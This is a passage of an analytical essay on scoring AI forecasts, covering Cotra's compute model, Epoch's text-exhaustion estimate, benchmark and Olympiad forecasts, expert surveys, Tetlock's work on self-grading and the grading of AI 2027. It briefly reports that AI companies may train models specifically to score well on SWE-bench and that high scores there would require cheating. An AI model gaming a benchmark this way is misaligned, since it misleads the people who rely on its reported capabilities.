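Alexander also checks the re-run's date of 2030 only against other forecasts, saying that it "matches the current vibes". By his own account, current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so Davidson's uncorrected median of 2043 would pass the same test. Current opinion is also partly based on the model. One forecaster says that Cotra's report was one of the main reasons he moved his own date from about 2050 to about 2030, because he disagreed with some of her inputs and substituted his own. If many forecasters did the same, their agreement with a corrected version of her model is weak evidence for that version.

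For the same reason, it is too early to give Cotra's published forecast a final score. Alexander says she gave less than a 10 percent chance to advanced AI arriving as early as today's typical median forecast. Suppose she gave exactly 10 percent to arrival by the end of 2030. If advanced AI arrives by then, her Brier score on that question will be 0.81 and her log score 2.30. If it doesn't, they will be 0.01 and 0.11. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, but that revision can't be used as the outcome when scoring her original forecast.

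### An input that absorbs every surprise

Even measurements of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows are in dispute. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* reports that it doubles every 6 to 12 months, or grows two to four times a year. Estimates published in 2025 range from about 3 to 60 times a year, but they measure different things. The highest describes how quickly developers cut the cost of matching a capability level that another system has already reached. Crox's cautious scenario assumes growth of 1.5 times a year to allow for critics who think Epoch's method exaggerates progress.

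These differences greatly affect the date. The table uses the simple equation, with computing power growing by a factor of 3.6 each year from 2020.

| Yearly growth of algorithms | Date |
|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2036 |
| 3x | 2032 |
| 10x | 2028 |
| 60x | 2025 |

The forecast in the last row has already failed. Either the true rate at the frontier is far below 60, twelve orders of magnitude is too short a distance, or the equation is wrong, and a defender of the model can choose whichever explanation they prefer.

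The trouble starts with the definition. Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, as one can count chips or dollars. Researchers infer it by asking how much computation an old method would have needed to match a new one:

$$\text{software gain} = \frac{\text{computation the old method needs}}{\text{computation the new method needs}} .$$

Any invention that improves performance for a given amount of training increases this ratio. If a rival method matched the old one with a hundredth of the computation, an analyst could record a hundredfold gain in software and report that the model still held. Like Yamashita's extrapolation for Go, the model would then cover every route but no longer predict anything about routes.

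Cotra's original forecast was testable because she published a number for algorithmic progress, growth of 1.3 times a year, and the evidence contradicted it. The forecast stops being testable when an evaluator replaces that number with whatever later performance implies and then credits the model for fitting. To prevent this, a forecaster could name the tests that will measure algorithmic progress, publish a range for it, and treat a result outside the range as evidence against the model.

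The model could also fail in two ways that the ratio doesn't show. First, the ratio assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of computation by about the same amount at every scale. One of Crox's reviewers pointed out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, performs better than older designs at large scale but worse at small scale, so its gain has no single value. Second, if the old method could never do the task with any amount of computation, the ratio is infinite.

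### Computation at the time of use

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is the hardest development to classify. Developers train these systems to work through a problem at length before answering, so their performance depends on both training and *test-time compute*, the computation used on each question. Effective compute in Cotra's equation refers only to training.

Alexander acknowledges that progress sped up at about this time, but he thinks the change was too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude and falls short of the kind of breakthrough the model's critics had in mind. A critic who replied to his essay on the forum LessWrong thinks the change explains much of the recent acceleration. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP, which is two or three times as much as GPT-4 and less than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about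 a hundred times as much as the one before. A model that tracks training compute alone would have predicted a much smaller improvement than GPT-5 showed.

A defender of Cotra answered that test-time compute gave the field about two years of progress almost free but can't keep doing so. Developers pay for training once, but longer reasoning adds a cost to every question, and at some point hiring a person is cheaper. This is a good reason to doubt the trend will continue at the same rate, though the defender concedes that the gain came from outside Cotra's model.

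Cotra's equation has no term for test-time compute, so test-time compute is a missing route. It is not yet an unmodelled alternative, because there is no outcome it could have changed. Its effect is hard to separate from that of better training, because reasoning models need extra training to make good use of longer answers. Crox suggests that the new methods might raise algorithmic progress from 3x to 10x a year. An evaluator who accepts that figure would record a wrong input instead of a missing route.

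The error in the growth of computing power is easier to classify. It was a wrong input, because analysts can measure that growth without looking at what AI systems can do. Most of the error in algorithmic progress up to 2024 also looks like a wrong input, because developers were improving the same general method that Cotra had described. The estimate of the training requirement could be too high or too low by a factor of thousands, and nobody will know until a system meets the requirement.

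### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, published the best-known attack on the report. As Alexander summarises it, Yudkowsky distrusted the biological guesses and expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Similarly, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 with any budget, but people could by 1920. Yudkowsky added that if the existing method would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find another one first.

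That last argument holds without identifying the other method. Suppose Cotra's route has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2053, and every year from 2021 there is an independent 2 percent chance that some other route gets there. The chance that neither has arrived by the end of 2053 is $0.5\times0.98^{33}$, or 26 percent, so the chance of arrival rises from 50 to 74 percent. The 2 percent is a catch-all probability. Yudkowsky was right that a forecast covering every route needs one, but his argument does not establish how large it should be.

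Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for the earlier date, but says that the existing method turned out to be fast and that no new one was necessary. Both judgments assume that human-level AI will arrive soon. If it does, through larger versions of today's systems, Yudkowsky will have been right about the date for a reason other than the one he stressed. The LessWrong critic gives him the win outright, which is also premature. Yudkowsky's forecast is easier to defend because it is vaguer. He ruled out late dates without committing to a probability for each year, so proper scoring rules can evaluate much less of his forecast.

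*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns assumptions the Biological Anchors report explicitly does not make about how developers will build advanced AI or how its estimates relate to an overall view of timelines. This is a fair defence of the core model, but it helps the headline forecast only if readers could tell that the date left something out. Cotra did distinguish steady improvement in algorithms from breakthroughs that make a previously impossible task feasible, but the study she relied on measured only steady improvement.

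The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's complexity hid its dependence on one assumption, that chips would keep getting cheaper. This criticism has not mattered much so far, because growth has been fast enough to bring the forecast date forward, perhaps to before chips stop getting cheaper. He also noted briefly that the estimate for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander calls him "spiritually correct". Nostalgebraist had found a weak input but did not say it was too low, so a reader who trusted it less could have moved the date in either direction.

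Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a more useful criticism in 2022. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than distributions for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. In the simple equation, if computing power grows by Alexander's expected 2.8 times a year, algorithmic growth of 1.3, 1.7 or 3 times a year gives a date of 2042, 2038 or 2033. Someone who gave each rate a one-third chance would have put a third of her probability on 2033, even without considering any new route.

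Some of the biological guesses drew a different objection. Alexander says that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours or days, barely changes the result. The LessWrong critic replies that if the extremes are baseless, a sensible average doesn't justify the method that produced them. He is right about the method, and Mitchell's 1970 temperature projection is a real example of errors cancelling to give a good result. But if the central guess alone gives nearly the same date, the extremes barely distorted the median, though they did affect how much probability the model gave to very early and very late dates.

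### Did the conclusion shape the inputs?

One reader of Alexander's essay questioned whether a wrong input explains anything. He suggested that perhaps Cotra's surroundings made a date around 2050 feel reasonable, and that if her estimate for algorithms had been higher, she would have changed another input to keep the date the same. He pointed to her 2022 update, which listed about five reasons for an earlier date. None was simply faster algorithmic progress, and she said most came from thinking and conversation rather than events. He took this to show that the original model could have given earlier dates if she had wanted it to.

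Alexander answered that she had only one suitable study of algorithms, so she had little freedom to choose a convenient figure. That is a reasonable defence of this input. Her adjustment to the study moved the date by about four years in the simple equation, too little to produce a twenty-year error. The defence does not cover the training requirement, where she had much more freedom. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who reviewed related work, says that changing only the distribution for the training requirement to one he finds reasonable gives a median of about 2030.

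The accusation is hard to test, because a forecaster who unconsciously aimed for 2050 could have written the same report as an honest one. It could also be made against Crox's correction, since he raised his estimate of what AI could do when leading developers were announcing that human-level AI was near, and his corrected date agrees with theirs.

### When text runs out

Epoch has also forecast a limit that could slow AI down. Developers train language models on text that people have written, and the supply grows slowly. If $S$ is the usable stock and the largest training run uses $D_0$ now, with use growing by a factor $g$ each year, the text runs out after

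$$\frac{\log(S/D_0)}{\log g}$$

years. This is the same calculation as Cotra's, with a limit in place of a goal.

In 2022 Epoch forecast that developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. It estimated that stock at about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In 2024 it revised its estimate to 300 trillion tokens, with exhaustion between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki.

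A rough version of the calculation gives a date inside that range. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. According to Longterm Wiki, training compute grew 4.4 times a year from 2010 to 2024. If developers enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion, text grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.1 times a year. Training text would then reach 300 trillion tokens by 2028, four years later. A stock three times as large would last only another year and a half, so running out of text when forecast would be poor evidence that Epoch had estimated the stock correctly, just as the 1970 peak was poor evidence for Hubbert's total.

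The estimated stock of text grew between the two forecasts mainly because Epoch changed what it counted as usable. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model as well as books and scientific papers do, and that a model could go through the same text several times without much loss. Both findings increased the amount of training that existing text could support, so the estimate depended on technique, as Hubbert's estimate of recoverable oil did.

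This makes the 2022 forecast awkward to grade. Two years before the deadline, Llama 3.1 was trained on more text than Epoch had originally estimated was available. The forecast was right if the criterion is a training set larger than 10 trillion tokens, but wrong if the criterion is that developers can't find more good text, because the limit rose before they reached it. Epoch's revision points to the second reading, since a forecast of exhaustion matters to readers only if developers run out of text.

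In 2024 Epoch discussed several substitutes for human text: text that AI systems generate themselves, other kinds of data, and methods that learn more from each token. But its range of dates for exhausting human text is conditional on developers increasing their use of it at the established rate, so the substitutes affect what exhaustion would mean for progress more than they affect the date. For example, a system that practises on mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers can improve without a matching increase in human text.

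The 2024 forecast is still unresolved in October 2026, in the first year of its range. If developers put more of their computation into such practice and into test-time compute, use of human text may grow too slowly to reach 300 trillion tokens by 2032. The headline date would then be wrong even if Epoch had measured the stock of text perfectly. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether use has reached that level, because the leading companies seldom publish the size of their training sets. Continued progress in AI would not settle the question, since it could occur either because the text had lasted or because developers had found a way to do without it.

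## Resolved forecasts of AI benchmarks and milestones

Forecasters have predicted how AI systems would score on particular tests a year or two later, and many of those questions have resolved, while forecasts of human-level AI may stay open for years. Some forecasters also wrote down their reasons, which makes it easier to tell whether they overlooked a way to reach a score or underestimated a trend.

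### MATH and MMLU

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the prediction platform Hypermind. Its forecasters predicted the best score by any system on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Of the other two, one tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos, and the other tests whether it can classify images altered to fool it.

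| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the forecasters made their prediction, the best MATH score was 6.9 percent. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they thought a score above 20 percent was extremely unlikely. They did not expect a score of 52 percent until 2025, three years after a model reached 50 percent.

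The size of the miss depended on when Google published the record result, from a model called Minerva. It happened to do so on 30 June 2022, the resolution date. If it had waited a day, the best score by the resolution date would have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high.

Hypermind's entry form also made the forecasts look worse. It limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, and a proper scoring rule cannot reward an honest forecast that they cannot enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The group gave about a 25 percent chance that the score would be above 50.3 percent by then, and Minerva reached 50.3 percent in 2022.

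"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and said that if this continued, progress would require better algorithms as well as scale. The results available in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which answered without working through the problem. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step, attempted each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. It was also larger, and Google had trained it on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Extrapolating from model size alone would have missed what the new techniques added, though Minerva's headline score doesn't show how much that was.

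Step-by-step reasoning and repeated sampling explain a good part of the miss on MATH, but they cannot explain the miss on MMLU. In June 2023 the best MMLU score was 86.4 percent, 14 points above Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5 percent from the previous summer. GPT-4 achieved that score after seeing five worked examples, without step-by-step reasoning. The gap came mainly from larger and better-trained models, a route to progress that forecasters already had in mind.

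In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) graded his forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had also listed in advance the ways MATH scores might improve and how many points each might add, so he could check his reasoning as well as his forecast.

| Source of improvement on MATH | His estimate in July 2022 | His estimate afterwards |
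|---|---|---|
| Better balance of model size and training data | 4 points, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2 points, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5 points, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| More mathematical training data | about 5 points | −1 |
| A better method than taking the most common answer | 8 points, perhaps 25 | 0 |

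Steinhardt's retrospective estimates are also guesses, since OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4. The 8 points for reasoning came from training GPT-4 on step-by-step solutions that had reached the right result, which the developers did only to tidy the format of the answers. Steinhardt had been thinking of better prompts. The last row is zero because the question's rules excluded a better method that the same developers found. It was worth about 10 points, but they trained it on data that the question did not allow.

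He had found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points, and by his count the actual gain was 18. His published median was still slightly above the result. He had also looked at the overall trend in scores, which seems to have made up for the routes missing from his list. He concluded that forecasters should leave room for "other" sources of progress, which amounts to including a catch-all probability.

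### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 people to forecast risks to humanity and try to persuade one another. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes.

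| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These probabilities give the superforecasters an average log score of 2.60 and the experts 1.55. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on progress in language models, and counting them as a single question reduces the ratio to roughly 3 to 1.

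Steinhardt had reached the same ranking in 2023, before the questions resolved, by using a newer Metaculus forecast in place of the outcome. That forecast gave the 2024 MMLU score a 50 percent chance of exceeding a level that the superforecasters had thought only 5 percent likely to be passed, and a 30 percent chance of exceeding the experts' equivalent level. He also found that many superforecasters had not known about Minerva when they made their first MATH forecasts. They later raised those forecasts, but not enough, and one participant cited the Hypermind results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

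Across all 38 questions, however, FRI found the superforecasters and experts almost equally accurate, and both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year were 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes respectively, but they removed 10,000.

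Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. FRI explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change rule but not enough to beat the trend rule.

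This result does not carry over to the AI questions. A forecaster who assumed no change in late 2022 would have predicted about 50 percent on MATH for 2024, and GPT-4 exceeded that by 19 points a year early. Continuing the trend is a better rule, but its forecast depends on when the trend starts. In 2021 the only visible trend was the slow rise in scores with model size. By late 2022 a straight line from MATH's first result to Minerva's pointed to a perfect score in spring 2024. Metaculus has reported that its combined forecasts on AI questions easily beat naive baselines. That is compatible with FRI's finding about individuals, although Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts.

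FRI had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose estimates of long-run risk to trust, but it found no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-run estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless proposes regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, partly to decide which forecasters should get more weight on longer questions. Short-run accuracy could still predict long-run accuracy despite FRI's result, but nobody will know for decades. In the meantime, the tournaments would show who forecasts well up to two years ahead.

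### The Olympiad gold medal

Before July 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the leading contender for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for high-school students. AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. In 2024, it and a geometry program together reached the silver level, after people had translated the problems into that language. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published just before the 2025 contest, used AlphaProof as the baseline for new systems to beat.

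A trader on the betting site Manifold reasoned similarly. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the trader expected the gold to come from AlphaProof more than from OpenAI's next reasoning model, because the existing one, o3, did so badly on Olympiad problems. But when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, another trader had already remarked that competition mathematics no longer seemed to need specialised training.

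Language models won the gold with proofs written in ordinary prose. In a thread that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, an OpenAI researcher described the company's system as an experimental research model that OpenAI would not release for several months.

Suppose a forecaster gave 82 percent to a gold by the end of 2025, with 70 points for formal systems such as AlphaProof and 12 for language models. She was right about the date but expected the wrong route. Her log score for the date is 0.20, which is very good. Under Guan's rule, which also scores the route, her score is 2.12 because she gave language models only 12 percent.

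It is less clear that the language models were an unmodelled alternative, even for someone who had considered only formal systems, because they may have changed the method without much changing the date. AlphaProof had already reached silver a year earlier, so a formal system might have reached gold at about the same time. The distinction matters little for the superforecasters of 2022, who gave too low a probability, 2.3 percent, to gold by any method.

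Whether the July result counted at all depended on the question.

- Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* accepted proofs in either formal language or prose, but required the system to keep to the students' time limits. AlphaProof had taken days over some problems in 2024, so speed could have ruled it out.
- Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) required an open-source system, so an unreleased model from OpenAI could not resolve it.
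- A related Metaculus question asked about a publicly available language model, which excluded OpenAI's system until its release.
- Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* relied on two outside organisations to verify the result.

Someone who forecast 2026 on the open-source question was therefore not wrong when the headlines announced a gold in 2025.

The systems that won gold at the 2025 Olympiad all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems earned perfect scores at the July 2026 Olympiad.

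### The AI Digest survey

In December 2024 the website AI Digest began collecting forecasts for the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Most came through its newsletter or posts on X. They tended to be early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
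|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
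| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The two near hits are less impressive than they look. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still submitting forecasts, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30 percent below the final result, and the median afterwards was around 10 percent too high. The overall figure of 40 percent came from averaging these two groups with opposite errors, much as Mitchell's errors cancelled in his 1970 temperature projection. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model tested on five of the seven problems. Epoch thinks other models might have scored higher, which would make the forecast too low.

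Epoch read the few dozen written explanations for Cybench and found two likely reasons for the miss. Some respondents had assumed the test was hard instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. The second group may have judged the technology correctly and still missed, because the published scores depended on what companies chose to disclose.

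Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Several argued that companies were training their models specifically to do well on it. Epoch found this reasonable and was puzzled that scores stopped near 80 percent, because it estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems were faulty. OpenAI has since audited 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that models failed most often, and found that at least 59 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a system that solved all the others would score about 84 percent. The median forecast of 88 percent was probably higher than a system could score without cheating.

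The median revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. Respondents might have confused annualised revenue, which projects the current pace over a full year, with the total for 2025, but only two of the 33 who explained their forecasts clearly did so. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, and the companies' combined figure had reached about $6.4 billion by December. But the outdated figure does not explain the low median. Revenue grew at a rate of about 2.5 times a year from August to December, and sixteen months at that rate turns $4.7 billion into $16 billion, which was the median forecast. Respondents had in effect continued the trend, but revenue then grew 4.8 times in a year.

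The survey also contained a clear case of an overlooked route. OpenAI grades how much its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and respondents gave a 30 percent chance that the grade would rise from "medium" to "high", which it did. Under the rules, a model could earn a "high" by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving people with basic training meaningful help in making a known one. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent anything new, and Epoch thinks they were right. The grade rose on the second criterion, help for people with basic training, which was written into the question.

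Respondents could also give a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. The share of ranges that contained it varied from 58 percent on revenue to 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and averaged 77 percent over the seven questions, close to the intended 80 percent. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found more overconfidence among his readers, who gave ranges for 2027 and 2030 that were supposed to be 90 percent certain. On his example question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer. He found the same overconfidence among those who expected rapid progress and those who expected little.

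As in the tournament, the camps did not differ clearly in accuracy. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue.

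### The expert panel in 2026

FRI now also runs a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Some of its questions are about record scores at the end of 2026, so the answers cannot be lower than the current records.

In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

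A reader cautioned in a comment that the set contained only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three, while GPT-5.2 solved five. Five successes out of 15 are consistent with a true success rate from about 15 to 58 percent. The question also counts the best score on any version of the set, so a lucky run can raise the result but an unlucky one has no effect. The experts' forecast was still too low for the question they answered, but the score exaggerates how much they underestimated the models' ability.

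The panel's forecasts look closer for METR's *80 percent time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on 8 May, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result exceeded the public's median within three weeks of the survey opening, but the experts' and superforecasters' medians could still prove right. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few late respondents may have seen the result before they answered.

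The panel has also forecast when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill. FRI now claims in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems match them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, and a new contest between AI systems and superforecasters on the same questions would settle it better than either's argument.

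### Missed routes and underestimated trends

The forecasters' written reasons contain few cases in which a method nobody had thought of made an otherwise sound forecast wrong. Minerva comes closest, but MATH's creators had already said that a better algorithm might be needed. Language models were a known route to the Olympiad gold, and people who doubted them underestimated how fast they would improve. On MMLU and revenue, the forecasters identified the right process but underestimated its speed.

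This conclusion is tentative because most forecasters gave no reasons, and those who did may have written down whatever was easiest to explain. A respondent who says she extrapolated the trend may not have considered what could break it, and her note would be the same whether a new method or a larger budget later proved her wrong. This makes the Hypermind forecasts especially hard to diagnose. Their low numbers could have come either from forecasters who overlooked step-by-step reasoning or from forecasters who knew about it and expected it to add a few points.

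Grouped by cause, the questions that forecasters missed amount to perhaps two or three surprises about AI capabilities, all in the same direction and all involving systems built on language models. One advance in language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2022 and 2023. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI researchers surveyed in mid-2022 expected systems to need years before they could write a high-school history essay, but the same advance let ChatGPT do it within months. The reasoning models that followed account for much of the jump on FrontierMath and for the Olympiad gold.

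Forecasters have also expected some milestones too early. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges that they were about right on the whole. But machines mastered language tasks sooner than the researchers expected, while progress in games and robotics was slower. By 2023, no system had met the milestones for folding laundry or playing Angry Birds.

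Individual enthusiasts have overshot by more. *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It also records a 60 percent forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would that year solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. None did, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.36. The superforecasters' 2.3 percent forecast for the Olympiad gold has a score of 0.95.

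## Self-grading and partial credit

Steinhardt graded his own AI forecasts, but he had published probabilities beforehand, so he had little room to be lenient. Many forecasters publish their predictions in words and later decide for themselves which ones came true and whether those that nearly did deserve partial credit.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

The best-known evidence on how people judge their own failed forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock's 1998 paper *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, which reported two studies of professional observers of world politics. In the first, experts tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone differently when that idea threatened a theory they favoured. In the second, experts whose forecasts had failed tended to accept that the outcome they predicted had nearly happened. Both tendencies were stronger in people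 who preferred simple, settled explanations.

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covered 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). Collins writes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that, over almost 20 years, Tetlock asked experts political and economic questions with three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. They rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, so Tetlock could treat them as probabilities and compare them with what happened.

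He placed the experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, to "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. The foxes forecast better. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the predictions of the best foxes explained 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, while those of the worst hedgehogs explained less than 7 percent.

When their forecasts failed, the experts defended them. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review with the same title as the book, lists seven defences:

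- The test of the forecast was flawed.
- An unlikely shock from outside changed the outcome.
- It was a close call.
- The forecast was right, but the timing was off.
- Nobody can predict such things.
- It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
- It was bad luck.

Forecaster A, whose benchmark fell to a rival method in 2026, could use several of these, and some might be true. Experts' selective use of them is the sign of bias. Collins reports that experts commonly called their own failed predictions near misses, but almost none made the same allowance for other people's.

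Tetlock also measured how far the experts changed their minds. He compared each change with the one required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

| Share of the required change that experts made | After a wrong forecast | After a correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |

Say an expert is 80 percent confident in her theory, and gives an event a 90 percent chance if the theory is right and a 30 percent chance if it is wrong. If the event doesn't happen, her confidence should fall to 36 percent. At the average rates in the table, a hedgehog's would fall only to 72 percent and a fox's to 54. If a second event with the same probabilities then happens, the fox's confidence would rise to 69 percent, fairly close to the correct figure of 63. The hedgehog's would rise to 85 percent, which is higher than before the first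 forecast failed.

Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than they had given. Someone who grades her own predictions from memory may therefore be too generous even if she makes no excuses.

### Adjusting scores for near misses

Tetlock tested whether the experts' defences would change his ranking. According to LeCompte, he tried giving extra credit for bold predictions that came true and adjusting for question difficulty and for disputes about what had happened. None of these changes raised the hedgehogs' scores to the foxes' level. Partial credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs more than the foxes, because they had more misses, but only an implausibly large amount made their scores equal.

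An invented example shows that the size of the credit matters, as does who receives it. Two experts, a hedgehog and a fox, forecast many events, each of which has a 60 percent chance of happening. The hedgehog always says 90 percent and the fox always says 70 percent, which gives them average Brier scores of 0.33 and 0.25 (lower is better). Suppose a grader gives credit for misses by recording each event that failed to happen as $c$, a number between 0 and 1, instead of 0. If only the hedgehog gets the credit, a $c$ of about 0.12 is enough for a tie. If both experts get it, a tie requires counting every failure as half a success ($c = 0.5$).

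This credit also makes the Brier score improper. A forecaster who believes an event has probability $q$ gets her best expected score by publishing

$$q + (1-q)\,c .$$

When $c$ is 0.5, the best forecast to report for an event with a 60 percent probability is 80 percent. The hedgehog and the fox tie because their forecasts are both 10 points away from 80 percent.

The results may not fully apply to people who publish AI forecasts. Collins points out that Tetlock's experts were answering a survey, probably often off the top of their heads, with no serious stakes and no risk of public embarrassment. A forecaster who publishes a scorecard has more reason to be careful, but also more reputation to protect.

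### The pace of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate all coding and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For numerical predictions, it used a *pace multiplier*, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 0.5 means that real progress is half as fast as in the scenario.

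The simplest way to calculate one is

$$m = \frac{\text{time the scenario took to reach a level}}{\text{time it took in reality}} .$$

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so the multiplier is 2/6, or 0.33.

For a measure that rises in a straight line, dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain gives the same answer. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. The actual gain was 2.5 points and the predicted gain was 13, so the ratio is 0.19. The benchmark's faulty tests explain little of the shortfall, because the actual score was well below the maximum they allow. A yes-or-no grade would record both predictions as misses and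 would not show the difference between them.

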